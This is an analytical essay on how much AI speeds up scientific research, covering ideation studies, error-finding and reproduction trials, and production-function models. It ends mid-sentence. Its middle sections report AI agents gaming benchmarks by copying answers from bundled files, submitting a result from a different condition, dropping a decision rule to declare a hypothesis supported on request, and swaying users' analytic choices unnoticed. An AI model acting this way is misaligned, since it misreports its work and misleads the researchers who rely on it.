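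The classifier also sorted messages about ideas by who supplied the starting point, which was usually the scientist. In about 35% of them the scientist brought a specific problem for ChatGPT to help with, in 36% the scientist asked it to improve an existing idea, and in 23% the scientist asked it to propose research questions. The remaining 6% fitted none of these categories. Liao and colleagues found that who supplied the starting point depended on how far the work had progressed. Scientists exploring a new direction often asked AI what to investigate, while those developing a specific question typically supplied the question themselves and asked AI to refine or evaluate it.

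The scientists followed up on about a third of requests, asking for clarification, checks or revisions. These follow-ups give a rough indication of how much work the answers created. Within the same kind of task, they were more common when the request called for greater expertise, which fits the idea that AI's help takes more effort to use where the work is harder. But a follow-up can mean that the first answer was promising, and a scientist who didn't follow up may have given up, or checked the answer in a laboratory notebook that wasn't available to the classifiers. 许 (2026) reports in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* that, in a survey of 251 of the participants, about 45% said they spent time checking or correcting AI's answers.

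That survey also produced separate estimates of AI's speedup for different stages, which is rare. Respondents thought that without AI, research coding would take nearly three times as long and coming up with ideas would take twice as long. Across all their research tasks, they estimated that AI made them about 1.9 times as fast for work of the same quality. We would expect coding to rank above ideas if AI helps most with work that is easy to check. However, all the participants had signed up for a programme that offered them advanced AI tools. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, one of the outside researchers whom 许 quotes, doubted the estimates because people are bad at judging their own productivity and AI enthusiasts are worse. If this bias inflated both estimates equally, coding would still show a larger speedup than ideas, but nobody has shown that the bias is equal.

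To protect the scientists' privacy, OpenAI had software classify the messages without anyone reading them, so nobody could check the labels by hand. Records from a single company's tools also miss whatever people do elsewhere. Codreanu and colleagues mapped 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini to a list of scientific tasks and compiled an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models. They found that scientists use chatbots for general analysis, coding and manuscripts but turn to specialised models for predictions and data in their own field. A biologist who gains most from software that predicts protein structures would look like a light user of AI in a chatbot's logs.

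The messages also don't show what became of the ideas. According to 许, Liao said that it is still an open question how many AI-generated ideas reach published papers and how influential those ideas are. Elisabeth Bik, a consultant on scientific integrity, worries that AI will steer researchers towards the same popular topics. To find out, researchers would have to follow the ideas after the conversation ends and compare them with ideas that people had without AI.

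## Tests of AI's help with research ideas and direction

Timing ideation alone would show an enormous uplift, because a chatbot can propose a research hypothesis in seconds, but it would miss any change in how often projects succeed. Suppose half of all projects like the ten-day sycophancy study give a useful result, so each useful result takes an average of 20 days of work. If AI cuts the time to choose a hypothesis from two days to an hour, each project takes just over eight days. But if the quicker choices are slightly worse and only 40% of projects succeed, a useful result still takes about 20 days. If AI instead saves no time but raises the success rate to 60%, a useful result takes less than 17 days, an uplift of 1.2.

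Research ideas vary greatly in value, and usually nobody knows how valuable one is until someone has carried it out. Tests of idea generation therefore use indirect measures, such as experts' opinions of a proposal, its resemblance to what researchers later did, or the result of a small experiment.

### Number, average quality and selection

AI can change the number of ideas a researcher has, their average quality, and the quality of the ones the researcher chooses to carry out. Progress depends on the quality of the ideas carried out, but many studies measure the number of ideas or their average quality instead.

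Suppose a researcher has time to try one idea and has four to choose from, which would turn out to be worth 2, 4, 4 and 10 points. AI adds eight more, each worth 5. The researcher now has three times as many ideas, and their average worth is still 5. What happens to the chosen idea depends on the researcher's judgement:

| How the researcher chooses | Expected worth without AI | Expected worth with AI |
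|---|---|---|
| Recognises the best idea | 10 | 10 |
| Picks at random | 5 | 5 |
| Rejects anything worth less than 5, but can't rank the rest | 10 | 5.6 |

In the last row AI does harm, because the researcher can no longer find the excellent idea among eight decent ones.

AI can help someone who recognises the best idea only if it produces one worth more than 10, which is more likely if its ideas vary a lot. If each idea is independent and equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10, the best of *n* ideas is worth 10*n*/(*n* + 1) on average, or 8 for four ideas and 9.2 for twelve. The gain from having more ideas would be larger if a few rare ideas were worth far more than the rest, and close to nothing if the extra ideas were variations on one theme. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a study of ideas for new products, found that AI's ideas were better than people's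 on average but more alike.

### Two studies of the same ideas

The best-known tests of AI's research ideas are two studies from Stanford. Both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, so they are now mainly of historical interest. However, few later studies have matched their design.

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one proposal each for a new way of prompting language models, on topics such as factual accuracy and safety. An AI agent wrote the same kind of proposal on the same topics. It looked up related papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed near-duplicates and ranked the roughly 200 that remained. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style, and 79 researchers wrote 298 reviews, scoring the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing which came from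 the AI.

Reviewers gave the AI proposals an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ones 4.84, a difference that held up in three statistical tests. The overall scores were 4.85 and 4.68, close enough to be chance. Si and colleagues also tested a third set, which Si had picked by hand from the same pool of AI ideas, and it scored 5.34 overall. If the extra half-point over the first AI set isn't luck, it came from better selection.

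The human proposals were probably not the researchers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it at about the top 43% of their past ideas. The reviewers barely agreed with each other. When one half of them picked the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The AI proposals were also about 30% longer, which may explain a little of the AI's advantage. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), where experts chose between pairs of AI proposals, the longer one won 53% to 59% of comparisons between systems of similar strength.

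The second study tested whether the scores would survive contact with results. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, randomly assigned 43 researchers an idea from the first study, 24 of them from AI and 19 from people. They spent 103 hours each on average, running the experiments and writing a short paper. Another 58 researchers then reviewed the papers and code blind, writing 181 reviews. These are the average scores for the same ideas before and after, again out of 10:

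| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points more than scores for the human ideas, depending on the measure, and all four differences were statistically significant. The human ideas ended with higher scores on every measure, but those final gaps could be due to chance when each idea is counted once. The study therefore gives good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

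Careless execution doesn't seem to explain the drop. Reviewers gave both groups the same average score for code quality and almost the same for faithfulness to the original idea. Before execution, reviewers had often assumed that a method would work, and afterwards nearly all of them discussed whether it had. In six of the AI projects, the researchers replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, which made those projects less impressive. Si and colleagues found the same pattern when they excluded these six.

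Scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases. For AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative, so a researcher who chose the AI proposals rated most exciting would have tended to pick ones that were rated less exciting than the others after execution.

### What newer models can do

Nobody seems to have repeated the second study using current models and having human researchers carry out the ideas. Newer studies mostly have AI do that work, which is cheaper but limits them to ideas that an agent can test quickly.

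In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that could implement hundreds of ideas from an AI model and show the model the results. When the task was to train a small model to solve maths questions, repeated rounds of ideas and experiments raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%. The best solution by a student on a Stanford course had reached 68.8%. The system also cut the time needed to train a small language model from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human solution took 2.1. In a separate experiment, they trained a model to propose ideas, rewarding it when the ideas worked. The average idea improved, so reporting only the average would have suggested progress in ideation, but the best idea did not improve because the model settled on a few simple ideas that were easy to implement.

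By October 2026, the best model could beat experts at one part of the ideas stage, choosing which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) had either a model or a human expert make this choice, while the same AI agent always wrote the code, so that coding skill didn't affect the comparison. Each of the eight tasks, such as curating training data, had a budget of 40 hours on a single AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared the models with the best expert on each task. A model that matches that expert's score with half the computing time gets a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 got a multiplier of 2.3 (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost per attempt. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months.

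This is strong evidence about designing experiments once somebody has chosen the problem and a way to score progress. Real projects seldom come with such a score. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from the models on four tasks, and Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop could be due to chance because there were only four tasks, and the comparison put the model at a disadvantage because the experts could see their scores. The test is also weak evidence about originality. An AI classifier examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found no components that were missing from the existing literature, but the experts' submissions had none either.

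Other tests let the model choose the problem and compare its choices with what researchers did. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with work published in 2026. The models reached about 18% of the human level at matching ideas. They often found the topics and methods that a field was taking up, but rarely the specific approach. In *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026), AI agents scored an average of 0.15 for matching the ideas behind human papers, or 0.29 when only the closest idea for each paper counted. They scored 0.36 for experiment design and 0.65 for writing up given findings.

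I put less weight on these scores than on TasteVal's. A model that proposed something better than anything published in 2026 would get no credit for it, and researchers often work on a topic because it is fashionable. But the scores fit a pattern in which AI is better at pursuing a given question than at coming up with the questions people choose.

### Choosing among the ideas

AI can now supply many worthwhile small experiments. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models seven recent papers and had them propose experiments in sets of five, ranking the experiments in each set before any were run. A separate agent then attempted all 415 experiments. AI auditors and literature checks classed 194 of them as sound, valuable and new, and 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way.

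The rankings were less useful. A model's top-ranked experiment was the auditors' favourite in 38% of sets, compared with 20% expected from a random pick. But the experiment the model had written down first did about as well, trailing the top-ranked one by 3 percentage points (confidence interval −8 to 15). Kanke had no human researchers for comparison, and AI models made all the judgements of value, so we don't know whether a person would have chosen better from the same sets.

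Baig and colleagues showed models 92 pairs of AI-written proposals for safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experienced safety researchers 60% of the time, and Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time. The margin of error for each model is about 10 percentage points, and almost all the models were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. The 77% comes from unusually clear cases, because the benchmark includes only pairs where researchers felt strongly confident after discussion and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. Before discussion and filtering, researchers' estimated agreement was 53%. People may therefore have only a small advantage over AI on ordinary pairs, and none of these proposals has been carried out to show who was right.

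*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports a large survey in which scientists rated AI-generated research ideas. The strongest influence on whether they would adopt an idea was how closely it resembled their own. This bias could leave scientists doing much the same research as before, even if AI gives them many suggestions.

### Anthropic's next-step test

Researchers also make many smaller choices of direction in the middle of a project. Anthropic tested how well models make these choices, using records of its own researchers' sessions with Claude from January to March 2026. The sessions dealt with open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, Anthropic found a moment when the researcher took the work off course for a while. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked each what to do next. Another copy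 of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

There were 129 such moments. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of them, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. To check the judge, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's move was already strong, and the models won only about 20%.

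Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so the 64% does not mean that Claude makes better decisions than the researchers. If a tenth of a researcher's decisions were detours and the rest were strong, win rates of 64% on the detours and 20% on the strong decisions would give Claude the better suggestion in about 24% of all cases. Detours would have to make up more than two-thirds of all decisions for Claude to win half.

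Even that wouldn't give us an uplift. A researcher who always followed the model's advice would often replace a good next step with a worse one. To benefit, they would need to know when they were about to take a detour, and a researcher who knew that would probably avoid it without the model's advice.

The judge's hindsight is another problem. Suppose the researcher spends an hour checking the training data before finding the bug in the sycophancy project's test script. A model that suggests checking the script would win because the judge knows where the bug was, even if the evidence at the time had made the training data the likelier cause. The judge can also see every drawback of the researcher's choice, while nobody has tried the model's. Similarly, the reviewers in Si's first study scored the AI ideas before anyone had run an experiment. A fairer test would restart the session from the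 same point and let an agent carry out both suggestions.

The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, since all the models were tested on the same moments. It suggests that Claude has improved at spotting alternatives to an unpromising direction. Some of the rise could come from newer models writing suggestions that appeal more to a judge model from their own family.

### People working with AI

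Most of these studies compare AI's ideas with people's, and very few measure uplift in ideation.

In *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) had 35 student teams write one-page proposals on set questions in machine learning and revise them a week later. About half the teams collaborated with AI and the others only with people. Human reviewers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, and the teams with AI scored 0.04 points higher, with a confidence interval from −0.31 to 0.40. The study could therefore have missed an effect of AI twice as large as the 0.18 points that a week of revision added across all teams. Teams with and without AI worked on the same question in only one of 20 cases, so Chen and colleagues don't treat the difference as an effect of AI.

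The study compared working with AI to collaborating with other people, not to working alone. Chen and colleagues could identify 19 people in the 18 AI teams and 31 in the 17 other teams from the questionnaires. Those counts are incomplete, but they suggest that many of the AI teams were a single student. If so, equal scores would mean that AI was about as useful as a second person, and that it considerably increased output per student. The study did not time the work, but students with AI reported a smaller speedup than they had expected.

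Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 score the proposals, and it scored the AI-assisted ones 0.18 points higher overall. This may mean that AI judges favour AI-assisted work, which would inflate estimates of uplift that rely on them, but the difference between the human and AI judges' results was small enough that it could be due to chance.

Nobody carried out the students' proposals, so the study measures only how good they looked. Execution used to be the expensive part, and the 43 projects in Si's second study took more than 4,000 hours of researchers' time. When a single agent proposed the experiments, Kanke spent about $15 on each set of five, including proposing, running and rerunning them. For small experiments at least, it would now be affordable to have some researchers choose with AI and others without, have the same agent carry out both groups' choices, and compare the results.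 TasteVal already has most of what such a trial needs. Its experts designed experiments without AI, so adding a second group allowed to use AI would show how much it improves experts' choices.

### A widely cited paper with no reliable data

In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an economics PhD student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. For several months, the paper seemed to have measured how AI changes the balance between having ideas and judging them. It described the introduction of an AI tool at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder, the paper claimed that teams with the tool produced 44% more new materials and filed 39% more patents. It also claimed to show in detail how scientists' time had shifted from generating ideas to judging the ones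 AI suggested. *Nature* covered the paper, and researchers discussed it extensively before any journal had accepted it.

MIT disowned the paper in May 2025 after an internal review. In *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), it said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists whom the paper thanked in a footnote, had reported their concerns to the university. They said that nobody should rely on the paper's findings in academic or public discussion.

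The shift the paper described is plausible, and the growing backlogs of untested ideas that scientists report would fit it. That plausibility probably helped the paper spread, but it doesn't justify using the paper's numbers. Any estimate of how AI changes the share of time scientists spend on each task needs another source if it relies on this paper.

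## Tests of AI's help with analysis and interpretation

The analysis stage is complete when the researcher has reached a correct conclusion and has the right amount of confidence in it, so that about 80% of the conclusions they call 80% likely turn out to be true. An AI agent can chart a folder of test results within minutes, but the chart alone doesn't meet that standard. In the sycophancy project, the correct conclusion might be that the evidence is inconclusive. Uplift in analysis is therefore the time a researcher needs to reach a correct conclusion without AI, divided by the time they need with it.

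### Checks and mistakes

Suppose an analysis takes six hours by hand. AI does the same work in one hour, and the researcher spends two hours checking it. The total is three hours, so the speedup is 2x, although the AI worked six times as fast as the person.

Checking won't catch every mistake. Suppose a quarter of the AI-assisted analyses later prove wrong, compared with a tenth of those done by hand, and the researcher redoes each wrong one correctly by hand. Each mistake takes up the time needed to redo the analysis, and more if the researcher finds it late. If they have already spent ten days on a follow-up project that relied on the wrong result, they lose another 80 hours.

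| | Expected hours by hand | Expected hours with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 6 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Mistakes cost six hours to redo | 6.6 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Mistakes also waste an 80-hour project | 14.6 | 24.5 | 0.6 |

In the last row AI slows the researcher down, even though every single analysis took half as long.

Now suppose the researcher skips the two hours of checking, and half of the AI's analyses are wrong. If mistakes only need redoing, the expected time is four hours, less than with checking. If they also waste a project, it is 44 hours. A mistake that nobody finds adds no hours, so a study that only timed the work would report the highest uplift for the least careful researchers. To measure uplift in analysis, an experimenter has to know the right answer, or at least some of the errors a careful analyst should find.

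I made up these error rates, but academic scientists' follow-up messages to ChatGPT and complaints from OpenAI's researchers suggest that people do spend time checking AI's work. In *AI is writing more research code*, Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones (2026) report that agents scored 77 to 81% on the test their team uses to hire research assistants. But they also report that the agents wrote complex code and left the reasons for their analytical decisions unclear, both of which make checking slower.

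### Finding errors in published papers

The best experiment at this stage, *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026), used papers with known errors. It randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams at seven events in 2024. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a social science paper, look for errors in its code and data, and propose two robustness checks (extra analyses that test whether a finding holds up).

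The human-only teams were not allowed to use AI. The AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. The AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT and were not allowed to read the paper, code or data themselves. An error counted as major if it could affect the paper's claims, for example by changing the dependent variable.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
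| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Minutes needed, where successful | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

The human-only and AI-assisted teams differed clearly only in the number of major errors they found. After adjusting for differences between teams and events, Brodeur and colleagues estimate that AI-assisted teams found 1.0 fewer major errors than human-only teams (confidence interval 0.3 to 1.7). They would have missed this disadvantage of using ChatGPT if they had recorded only whether and how fast teams reproduced the results.

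I wouldn't treat the harm as settled, though. The number of major errors found varied a lot between human-only teams, so a few very successful teams could have raised the average. The share of already known errors that teams missed was only 4 percentage points higher for AI-assisted teams (confidence interval −5 to 14). The average team in the experiment missed about 85% of the known errors, so people were not a reliable safeguard either.

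In later focus groups, participants from AI-assisted teams said that AI had sped things up, although the recorded times show no speedup. People may therefore overestimate how much AI speeds up analysis, as METR found they did in coding. This evidence is weak because the groups included only eleven people from those teams, who spoke months after most of the events and already knew the main results.

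The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now very old. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with newer models, but AI working alone has become far better at finding errors. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested AI systems on papers that evaluate government policies and measured recall, the share of true errors that a system detects. The first reasoning models had a recall of around 30%. About eighteen months later, by February 2026, the best models had reached about 83%, and in July one reached 99%.

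The 99% recall is for papers with a single error, and recall falls when a paper contains several. It also covers only the kinds of error on the benchmark's list. Recall doesn't count false alarms, which Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured separately, using an older model. If a system flags ten problems in a paper and each takes a researcher fifteen minutes to check, checking them all takes two and a half hours, whether or not the problems are real. Even so, a team with a 2026 model would probably do much better than Brodeur's AI-assisted teams at finding ordinary coding errors. The benchmark doesn't test how well people handle the flags, so the team's advantage over one without AI may not be as large as the recall figures suggest.

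### Rerunning the code

AI has also improved quickly at reproducing results. *CORE-Bench* (2024) is a set of 270 tasks based on 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. An agent receives a paper's code and data and must get the code running and answer questions about the output. According to Anthropic, AI systems had a success rate of about 20% in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark (scored close to 100%) fifteen months later.

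High scores made the benchmark's faults easier to see. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read the logs of successful agents and found errors in 15 of the hardest tasks and shortcuts in 20. The shortcuts let an agent copy the answer from a file that came with the code instead of running anything. After they corrected the tasks, the best agent still scored 100%. But *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out that the benchmark's papers came from a website that hosts code in a form that already runs. In some fields, more than half of computational results fail to reproduce even with the original code and data.

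A reproduced result can still be wrong. If an agent reran the sycophancy project's test script without fixing its bug, it would get the same numbers as the researcher and full marks on a test like CORE-Bench. Interpreting the result means asking whether those numbers answer the research question, which requires looking beyond the code's output. In Brodeur's experiment, almost every human-only team reproduced its paper's results, but most of the known errors went unnoticed. Anthropic still lists knowing which results to trust among the things people do better than AI.

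Some of the agents' failures on the corrected tasks were small-scale failures of interpretation. Of 56 failures, 18 came from a wrong computation or reporting the wrong measure. One agent calculated all four scores in a paper's comparison but reported the wrong one. Another couldn't find the data, searched the web for the published result, and submitted a number from a different experimental condition.

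The agents were also poor judges of their own work. The five agents Nadgir and colleagues tested reported an average confidence of 32% but succeeded 93% of the time. Underconfidence alone would be easy to correct, but none of the agents could tell its right answers from its wrong ones better than chance. At two hours per check, a researcher would need 200 hours to check 100 such results, compared with 14 hours if the agent could reliably flag the 7 wrong ones. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott likewise found their error detectors' confidence scores too unreliable to decide when a person can skip the review.

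Nadgir and colleagues also ran a small randomised trial, the closest thing to a trial of AI-assisted analysis in machine learning. Five of them tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers, half from machine learning and half from social science. They worked by hand in 25 sessions and used an agent running GPT-5.4 in another 25. The manual sessions lasted 2.11 times as long as the agent sessions. The true ratio is probably higher, because five manual sessions hit the three-hour limit and none of the agent sessions did.

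In 19 of the 25 sessions with AI, the agent did everything after the initial setup. The evaluators most often credited it with setting up the software and running the code, which are implementation work. Nobody could check whether the reproductions were correct, since there was no verified answer to compare them with. The trial also didn't measure how well people understood the paper afterwards, and someone who has struggled with the code for two hours may know more about its weaknesses. So the 2.11 figure is a good estimate, for five people, of the time to get a result, but we can't use it for the time to reach a correct conclusion.

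### From an estimate to a verdict

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) looked at the calculation separately from the conclusion. They asked two agents, Claude Code and Codex, whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 teams of human researchers had already studied with the same data. Each agent ran the whole analysis twenty times. The agents' estimates were broadly similar to the human ones, and most showed no clear effect.

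Alizadeh and colleagues then varied the instructions. When the prompt gave the agents an anti-immigration researcher's point of view, they chose different methods, but their overall estimates and verdicts stayed the same. The agents did better here than human researchers with such views, whose estimates had leaned in the expected direction. But when the prompt told the agents to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of Claude Code's runs that declared it supported rose from 10% to 90%. Its estimates hardly changed, so comparing them alone would not have revealed the problem. Claude Code mostly reversed its verdicts by leaving out the rule for turning estimates into a verdict, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and statistically significant. The researchers report this reversal for only one of the two agents.

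Few researchers would give such a blunt instruction, but milder versions occur in practice. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps a company's staff analyse A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on randomly chosen users. Some staff had the agent search for any seven-day period with a significant result, or look for a valid reason to drop an inconvenient date. If a change has no effect and someone makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. People have always been able to search for significant results like this, but each comparison used to take some work. The company now audits sessions for such requests.

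Agents also make a new kind of correction possible, because they can redo an analysis from scratch with no memory of the first attempt, which a researcher can't do. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) proposes running the same agent repeatedly on random parts of the data to estimate how much more often it picks an analysis when the result looks favourable, then using that estimate to correct the reported statistics. The method accounts for the agent's selection, but if a researcher runs the agent five times and keeps the best report, each repetition would need to include that step too.

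### Who settles the judgement calls

Data often support more than one reasonable conclusion, which leaves no known right answer to score against. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how much an AI agent influences people in such cases. Fifty specialists in causal inference, the study of cause and effect in data, analysed a dataset with the agent and recommended whether to continue a policy. Four points in the analysis had two defensible options, and a coin flip decided which one the agent would favour, without the participants' knowledge.

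Across four decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The agent's preferences on those decisions correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. When asked to justify their choices, 77% of participants repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

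Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. The trial also had no group without AI, so it doesn't measure uplift. But it casts doubt on the two hours of checking in the example above. If the researcher comes to share the agent's reasons while working with it, the check is less independent than it looks and may miss more of the agent's mistakes. The trial also makes the records of who makes decisions in Claude Code sessions harder to interpret, because some planning decisions credited to users may have been the agent's preferences that users approved.

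### Adoption and missing trials

Many researchers now use AI for data analysis, but few used agents for it at the start of 2026. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March and found that 81% had used AI in their research and 20% used coding agents more than once a week. The share using agents that often was 39% among economists and 6% in public health. Of those who used coding agents, 97% had AI write code for analysing data. The survey recruited people by offering access to Claude, so it probably overstates adoption. It also doesn't show how many let the agent interpret the output. Anthropic is running a randomised experiment that gives some researchers access to Claude Code, but had not published the results when the survey came out in May.

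The small trial by Nadgir and colleagues is nearly the only test in machine learning, and there seems to be no randomised trial of AI-assisted analysis in alignment research. The social science results may apply to coding errors, which are similar in both fields. They are a weaker guide to questions such as whether a model has become less sycophantic or has only learned to recognise the test.

An experiment Anthropic published in April 2026 shows why those questions are harder. Claude agents worked on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours. People had fixed the scoring in advance, so reading the result took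 almost no judgement. But the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so a researcher who took the 97% as the answer would have reached the wrong conclusion.

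## Combining the gains at each stage into a total

Suppose we measure each stage of the ten-day sycophancy project and find that AI makes ideation 1.2 times as fast, implementation 5 times and analysis 1.5 times. I made these numbers up, but most of the evidence also puts implementation well ahead. Averaging the three speedups overstates the total for a researcher who does the same project as before, whether we use a plain average, which is 2.6, or one weighted by the stages' time shares of 20%, 50% and 30%, which is 3.2.

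With AI, ideation takes 1.67 days instead of two, implementation takes one day instead of five, and analysis takes two days instead of three. The project takes 4.67 days, so the uplift is 10/4.67, or about 2.14. For any fixed mix of work,

U = 1 ÷ (s₁/g₁ + s₂/g₂ + s₃/g₃)

where each *s* is a stage's time share before AI and each *g* is its speedup. Here that is 1/(0.2/1.2 + 0.5/5 + 0.3/1.5).

### Amdahl's law

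If implementation took no time, the project would still take 3.67 days, an uplift of 2.73. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that limits how much faster a program can run when only part of it is sped up. Anthropic has used it to explain why human code review became a bottleneck as its staff produced more code.

Analysis now takes the largest share of the time, at 43%, followed by ideation at 36% and implementation at 21%. Halving the two days that analysis still takes would save one day, the same as making implementation instant.

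The formula also shows that a mistake about analysis, where we have the fewest measurements, can change the total more than a large mistake about implementation. If the true speedup for implementation were 3 instead of 5, the total would fall from 2.14 to 1.88. If AI didn't speed up analysis at all, the total would fall to 1.76.

It's also easy to use the wrong time shares. A manager who surveys the team today would find 36%, 21% and 43%, and putting those into the formula gives an uplift of only 1.60. When the shares are measured after AI arrived, the total uplift for a fixed mix of work is the sum of each stage's share multiplied by its speedup, which again gives 2.14.

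### When the mix of work changes

Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs the same amount of each kind of work. But a researcher who can implement experiments five times faster would probably run more of them, perhaps testing three training methods instead of one.

Economists describe such choices with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of different inputs into the value of the output. The most common one is the Cobb-Douglas function:

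value = ideation^0.2 × implementation^0.5 × analysis^0.3

The exponents are the time shares before AI. METR's software engineer example used a Cobb-Douglas function with two equal exponents, since the value of a day's work was the square root of the product of documents and pull requests. Under this function, the best way to divide time doesn't change when one stage speeds up. The researcher still spends half their time on implementation and gets five times as much of it done, along with 1.2 times as much ideation and 1.5 times as much analysis. The value of ten days' work rises by a factor of 1.2^0.2 × 5^0.5 × 1.5^0.3, or about 2.62.

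Unlike Amdahl's law, the Cobb-Douglas function puts no limit on the total gain from speeding up one stage. If implementation took no time, value would be unlimited, which can't be right when somebody still has to interpret the results.

The constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES, covers both cases and everything between them:

U = (s₁g₁^(σ−1) + s₂g₂^(σ−1) + s₃g₃^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution. At 0 the formula becomes Amdahl's law, and as σ approaches 1 it becomes Cobb-Douglas. These are the results for the sycophancy researcher, assuming that they divide their time in the best way:

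| Elasticity | Uplift in value | Time on ideation | Time on implementation | Time on analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| 0 (fixed mix) | 2.14 | 36% | 21% | 43% |
| 0.5 (complements) | 2.36 | 28% | 34% | 38% |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.62 | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| 2 (substitutes) | 3.19 | 8% | 78% | 14% |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Researchers shift time towards the slow stages when the stages are complements, because extra experiments are worth little until somebody has planned and interpreted them, and towards the fast stage when they are substitutes. The first and last rows are useful as bounds. As Cunningham shows for two kinds of task, the total gain can't be lower than Amdahl's law gives or higher than the largest speedup. The last row is unrealistic for research, since it would require someone to run experiments all day without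 choosing them or reading the results.

Time records could narrow this range. In the CES model, AI changes the ratio of implementation time to analysis time by a factor of (5/1.5)^(σ−1). If the ratio was 5 to 3 before AI and the researcher now spends equal time on the two, σ is about 0.58. Cunningham recommends measuring time shares both before and after AI for this reason. The method relies on accurate estimates of the speedup at each stage, and on people dividing their time sensibly.

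Cunningham also warns against assuming a constant elasticity when the time savings are large, and compares AI to a technology that turns lead into gold. If gold became 99% cheaper, people would start using it in place of steel or bronze, which they hardly ever do at today's prices. Similarly, if an experiment took a minute instead of a week, researchers might try every version and skip much of the thinking about which one to run. Experiments might then replace ideation far more easily than they do today.

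### What eight times as much code implies

Thomas Kwa of METR started from output, so he did not need to measure a speedup. According to Anthropic, the amount of code its average engineer merged per day was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, and by the second quarter of 2026 was eight times the old level. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

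In July 2026, Kwa asked what the eightfold rise would imply if the new code were as good and as concise as the old. Kwa divided a researcher's work into coding and everything else, and assumed that AI speeds up only the coding. Kwa also assumed that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, roughly the median of what people Kwa asked found reasonable. With a Cobb-Douglas function, the uplift is 8^0.5, or 2.83.

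We might expect this to depend heavily on the elasticity, but it barely does:

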